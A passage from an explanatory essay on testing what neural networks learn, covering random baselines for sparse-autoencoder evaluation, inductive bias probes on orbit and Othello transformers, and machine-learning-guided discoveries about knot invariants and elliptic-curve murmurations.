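They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first is the share of variance explained. The second is interpretability, tested by having one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. The third is the accuracy of a probe that sees only the most useful latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment. The fourth is causal editing, which replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

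On each measure, the best restricted version scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores come from different restricted versions, and none of them did well on everything, as the BatchTopK results show.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
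| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across two language models and three training runs per version, fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Training improves the scores, but less than one would expect if they measured the discovery of real features.

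The version that did best is also less random than it sounds. A direction that moves 37° from its starting point can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was initially at right angles to it, so it can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing a tighter limit of about 18°, which allows a similarity of only 0.31. With this limit, probing scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68, still not far below the trained SAE.

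The size of the search partly explains the probing scores. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, and the score used the best one for each concept. With so many candidates, some will match a concept by luck.

Latents might be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the probe five latents, and the trained SAE's lead over the best restricted version grew from 3 points to 5. They regard this result as evidence against the idea, but the larger lead gives it some support. Even if the idea is correct, it would not justify the common practice of naming and editing latents one at a time.

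### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language models rather than the SAEs. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each latent, and they scored how well the description identified the words that activated it.

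In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar. Scores fell close to chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise at every occurrence, which shows that the method can fail. They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare, and that a random network preserves or even strengthens this structure. An SAE can then find a clear latent for a particular word in a network that has learned nothing.

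The latents did differ in the range of words they responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, latents in every layer mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but they object to the average scores because those don't reveal the difference.

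In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap is also clear in their smallest models but narrows as models grow. They add that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare. Researchers who use SAEs are divided about the method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published a large collection of SAEs, gave the method lower priority after poor results on practical tasks.

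None of this shows that the features found in trained models are false. If random features can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that a feature is real, but the feature may still be real. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

TopK's success with known features also remains encouraging, and it again did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. This advantage may still carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues conclude otherwise because restricted versions of TopK also scored nearly as well as trained ones on real models. By their own argument, though, these scores don't reveal whether an SAE has found the real features, so they can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

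### Three checks to demand

A random baseline should go through the same analysis as the real model, including any search for the best latent or layer. What to randomise depends on the claim being tested.

| What to randomise | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The labels, as in a control task | The probe can memorise the answers |
| The directions or encoder of an SAE | The score doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |
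| The weights of the model under study | The structure comes from the text or the network's design |

The gap between the real and random scores matters more than the real score, and it takes several training runs to tell whether the gap is stable.

**A planted distractor** tests methods that work without labels. The researcher adds an irrelevant feature to a random half of the inputs and checks whether the method sorts by it. If it does, the method should not be trusted on questions nobody can answer. Passing shows only that the method resisted the distractors in the test. A random word is easy to add, but a character's opinion is a better test because real text is full of opinions.

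Any claim that the model uses a feature the method found requires an intervention. The researcher predicts which outputs should change and which should not, then removes or changes the feature in the activations. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so the researcher should also make changes of the same size in random directions as a baseline. Even a precise edit may not show that single latents are the model's own units, since SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting points were as good at editing facts as fully trained ones.

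## Testing whether a model has learned the rule behind its data

Changing a network's activations can show that it uses some feature for its original task, but a network can use sensible features and predict well without learning the rule that produced its data. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also gives the force on each planet. Someone who knew only the ellipses would forecast a planet's position about as well as someone who knew the law. To tell the two people apart, we would have to ask them about something else, such as the force.

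*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test for foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data, usually by prediction, and then adapt them to many tasks.

### The inductive bias probe

The test requires a proposed rule that specifies the state behind each input. In a board game, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the position on the board. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, and finetune a separate copy of the model on each. If the model has learned the rule, its copies should give the same answer to inputs with the same state, and should be able to give different answers to inputs with different states. Vafa and colleagues call this test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in the previous section, it uses only the model's answers, not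 its activations.

When the answers are 0 or 1, there are two measures, each averaged over all the tasks:

R-IB = share of same-state pairs that get the same answer

D-IB = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same answer

The R stands for respecting the state and the D for distinguishing it. One of the paper's own test cases, a walker on a line, makes a convenient example. The walker starts at position 1 and at each move steps right, steps left or stays. Take four inputs:

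- A: right, stay, stay (ends at position 2)
- B: stay, stay, right (ends at position 2)
- C: right, right, stay (ends at position 3)
- D: right, stay, right (ends at position 3)

Each task assigns 0 or 1 to every position at random. Suppose the finetuned copies answer as follows.

| Correct answers for positions 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D | Matching same-state pairs | Matching different-state pairs |
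|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

Six of the eight same-state pairs match, so R-IB is 0.75. Eight of the 16 different-state pairs match, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because half of the random tasks give both positions the same answer. Neither measure means much alone, because a model that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, and one that guesses at random has the same D-IB as a perfect learner but an R-IB of 0.5. The published scores use a different scale, where 1 is perfect for both.

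### Good orbits, wrong forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Planets move little between observations, so even a crude forecast gets a high R². But the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that each planet would stay where it was.

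The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. The researchers finetuned copies of the transformer on 100 small tasks, each a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also finetuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

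F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what formula the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches through formulas built from a list of operations for one that is short and fits well. They ran it on five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

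As a check, symbolic regression was also run on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state. This method predicts the force from the two training examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it. However, this comparison doesn't show that any transformer could have learned the law from positions.

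Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. There is strong evidence that it lacks the right law, but weaker evidence that it has several wrong ones. All five samples came from the same finetuning procedure, and symbolic regression returns a formula even if the predictions follow none, so the five odd formulas may just be different fits to the model's errors.

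A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so it can't be inferred from the planet's positions, which may also make the task seem unfair. To address this, the researchers included two known forces from each test system in the finetuning data, so that the transformer could learn about the masses. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. In a third test, on the planets of our solar system, they removed the masses from the problem by scaling the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1. The force predictions were poor in all three tests.

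### Boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

For the inductive bias probe, the state was the whole board. Two random games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by spotting reordered move lists. To prevent this, the researchers tested openings that all used the same ten moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for R-IB and 0.624 for D-IB. A transformer with the same architecture but random starting weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to play had not made the network any better at grouping inputs by board.

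The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by their legal next moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the pretrained transformer was more likely to give such boards the same answer. Its D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. All five kinds of network showed this pattern. When the researchers finetuned a network to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

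A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the board from pretraining. On a larger task, deciding which colour has more discs, pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on such tasks, and give correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three of them, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's tables gives the same sizes but with minus signs, so networks with higher probe scores tended to be less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. These results give no reason to use the probe to predict how well a model will adapt to new tasks.

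### Evidence that Othello models track the board

Earlier studies had found a representation of the board inside such a network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves, then trained nonlinear probes to read the state of each square from its activations. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the network had random weights. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to match a slightly different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

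The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered this objection by showing that linear probes, which do poorly when the labels are "black" and "white", work well when the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The researchers could also edit the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which is much simpler than the original intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer transformer.

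A good baseline for these probes is how much of the board someone could guess without working out any flips, for example by assuming each disc still belongs to the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with such baselines and concluded that the evidence for a board representation is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tested seven types of language model and also supports the idea that they represent the board.

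These findings are compatible with the poor results on the inductive bias probe. The interventions show that the network uses an internal board to choose legal moves. The probe shows what copies of a network learn from 100 examples of an unrelated task. They may well learn to use the set of legal moves, since the original training rewarded the network for making that set easy to read off. Vafa and colleagues also cite work suggesting that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb, instead of one general procedure. Such a network could get nearly every board right without containing the rules of Othello in the short form a person would write down.

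### A network that finds ellipses and one that finds forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out no more related than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and the best linear map from the learned vectors back to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. That is too imprecise to calculate distances well, and gravitation depends on distance.

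Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. At first, small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the training inputs taught the transformers to recover from such errors, and they then predicted orbits better than the versions that used bins.

What they learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Newton's laws imply that over a short time step Δt,

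next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only the last two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Linear probes found this difference:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
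|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

This is a good explanation of how a model can predict accurately with the wrong rule. The network that saw a hundred positions also made more accurate forecasts, so choosing by test error would have favored the network that learned Kepler's ellipses over the one that learned Newton's forces.

The evidence for forces is still indirect. Even the network that fitted ellipses had an R² of about 0.9 for the force, so a high R² alone means little here. Liu and colleagues used probes, rather than finetuning on new tasks, to identify what the networks had learned. They also simulated every planet around the same star, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. They chose to show the networks two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

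Researchers can recover the full law from a network if they build more physics into it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectory data for the sun, the planets and their large moons. A graph network represents each body as a point and the influence of one body on another as a link between points. They built in Newton's laws of motion, including the rule that acceleration is force divided by mass, but left the network to learn the masses and the formula for the force. They then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that computes the force and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had explored the same approach.

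Lemos and colleagues say that applying symbolic regression directly to the trajectories would have been impractical. The network made the search manageable by isolating one function with a few inputs. Vafa and colleagues accept this result and consider building in this kind of prior knowledge a promising way to improve their own models, but the approach requires knowing part of the answer in advance.

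### What this says about larger models

The orbit transformer is a counterexample to the claim that any model that predicts very well must have found the underlying law. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even if the model is small. But it provides little evidence about whether today's large language models can use such laws, because their training data includes physics textbooks, while the orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates.

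Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the law as well as know it. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes how Claude completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, which takes far more than pattern matching on familiar examples.

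A fair test of current models would need many new tasks with a known state, including some whose laws aren't in any textbook. The full inductive bias probe takes a lot of compute, and outside researchers usually can't finetune the leading models as freely as it requires.

### A theorem about knots

A network can help people find a law even if it doesn't contain the law itself. It can show that a relationship exists and which inputs matter, and people can then look for the law. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used this approach to study knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space.

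Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number written σ. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. Researchers suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds. To test this, they trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a long list of geometric invariants, and it did much better than chance.

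They then measured how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in each input, a technique called gradient saliency. Three inputs stood out, and a second network trained on only these three was almost as accurate. They describe the shape of a tube around the knot. One is a length λ, measured along the knot, and the other two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which describes a path once around the tube. By studying these three, the mathematicians found a single quantity with a simple relationship to the signature:

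slope = real part of (λ / μ)

Examples from the companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), show that the slope is close to twice the signature.

| Knot | Slope | Twice the signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁, the stevedore knot | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 12n242, a pretzel knot | −18.2 | −16 | 2.2 |
| 12a52 | −18.6 | −16 | 2.6 |

The team first conjectured that the gap could never exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant:

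|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

This conjecture is false, even though several large datasets, drawn in different ways, agreed with it. The mathematicians found counterexamples by building knots with extreme amounts of twist. For large q, giving q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction lowers the slope by about 9q but lowers twice the signature by only about 8q. The gap between them therefore grows by about 1 with each full twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Random samples contain hardly any knots like this, so collecting more of them would probably only have made the conjecture look safer.

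The theorem they eventually proved includes another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, which is roughly half the length of the shortest loop around a feature of the space:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Heavy twisting creates very short loops, so the injectivity radius shrinks and the limit on the gap rises. The injectivity radius had already ranked among the network's next most relevant inputs. The proof does not give the value of c, but the examples show that it is at least 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough.

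### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists learn about a curve by counting its solutions in clock arithmetic with a prime number p of hours. There are usually about p solutions, and the difference is written

aₚ = p − number of solutions

On a clock with 11 hours, the example has 16 solutions, so a₁₁ is −5. A curve's rank describes how many solutions it has in fractions. The rank is 0 if there are finitely many, and the example has rank 1. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions in clock arithmetic too, so their values of aₚ tend to be negative.

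He, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Murmurations* how they found an exception to this tendency. They represented each curve by a long list of its aₚ values and applied standard methods to the lists. Logistic regression distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96%. The first principal component also separated the two ranks, although PCA was not given the ranks. The component's weights rose and fell in waves as p increased. This suggested averaging aₚ over many similar curves. The table shows averages for 446 groups of curves whose conductor, a measure of complexity, is between 200 and 400.

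| | p = 11 | p = 53 | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rank | 1.08 | −1.48 | 0.70 |
| Odd rank | −1.94 | 1.51 | −1.79 |

At 11 the curves of odd rank have more solutions on average, at 53 they have fewer, and at 97 they have more again. The researchers called these waves murmurations, after the swirling flocks of starlings. When the plots are stretched to the same width, the peaks fall in the same places for curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000, and 20,000 to 40,000. The three sets share no curves, so chance is a very poor explanation for the match.

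The machine learning was simple. More sophisticated methods also detect murmurations, but He and colleagues say that the output of these methods mostly reflects quantities that number theorists already knew were related to rank. Experts have said that anyone who took the right average could have seen the waves in data available in the 1950s.

Mathematicians have since proved that murmurations occur in several related families. Nina Zubrilina gave the first unconditional proof, with an exact formula for the waves, for a family of modular forms, which are functions with many symmetries. Elliptic curves correspond to only a small part of that family, so the proof doesn't settle the original case. Cowan (2024), in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures*, derived a version for elliptic curves, but only by assuming other unproved conjectures.

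*Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (Sawin and Sutherland, 2025) conjectures an explicit formula for murmurations when elliptic curves are sorted by the size of the numbers in their equations. It proves a similar statement in which whole numbers without small prime factors replace primes. The formula agrees well with a large set of curves, apart from a slight downward bias that shrinks with more curves. Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects "grim" for a proof that covers curves sorted by conductor, as in the original discovery. The murmuration conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to He.

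### From a pattern to a result

The first step in following up a pattern this way is to **isolate the inputs that matter**. Saliency scores are only a guide, because when two inputs are correlated, both may score moderately or one may score high and the other low. Retraining on only the selected inputs, as the knot researchers did, shows whether they are enough, and retraining without them shows whether other inputs carry the same information.

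A pattern written as a formula with a stated range can be tested and shown to be wrong. Finding the right variable for the formula can take several attempts. Murmurations disappeared when Sutherland sorted curves by height and averaged each aₚ separately. They reappeared when researchers averaged over primes p with similar ratios to each curve's conductor, which suggests that this ratio matters more than p itself.

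**Counterexamples are most likely at the extremes.** Researchers can find them by working out what would make one side of the formula grow while the other stays the same, then building such a case. With patient data they can't build cases, but they can look for unusual patients or collect data where the proposed cause and its rivals would lead to different outcomes.

In mathematics the last step is a proof, but a pattern can be useful before it is proved if it predicts something new. In *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, Hua and Mok (2026) conjectured that the waves for primes also describe squares, cubes and higher powers of primes, and proved it for Zubrilina's family. They used the conjectured pattern to choose extra inputs for a model that predicts a quantity closely tied to whether a curve's rank is even or odd. The extra inputs raised that model's accuracy by 0.74 percentage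 points, but lowered the accuracy of another model that had to tell three ranks apart.

A law of nature cannot be proved, so researchers have to test its predictions against new observations. Lemos and colleagues recognised their formula as Newton's law of gravitation, which physicists had tested for more than three centuries. A formula that nobody recognised would need tests on bodies outside the training data, preferably where rival formulas give different predictions. Newton's law passed such a test in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations based on the law had placed an unseen planet.
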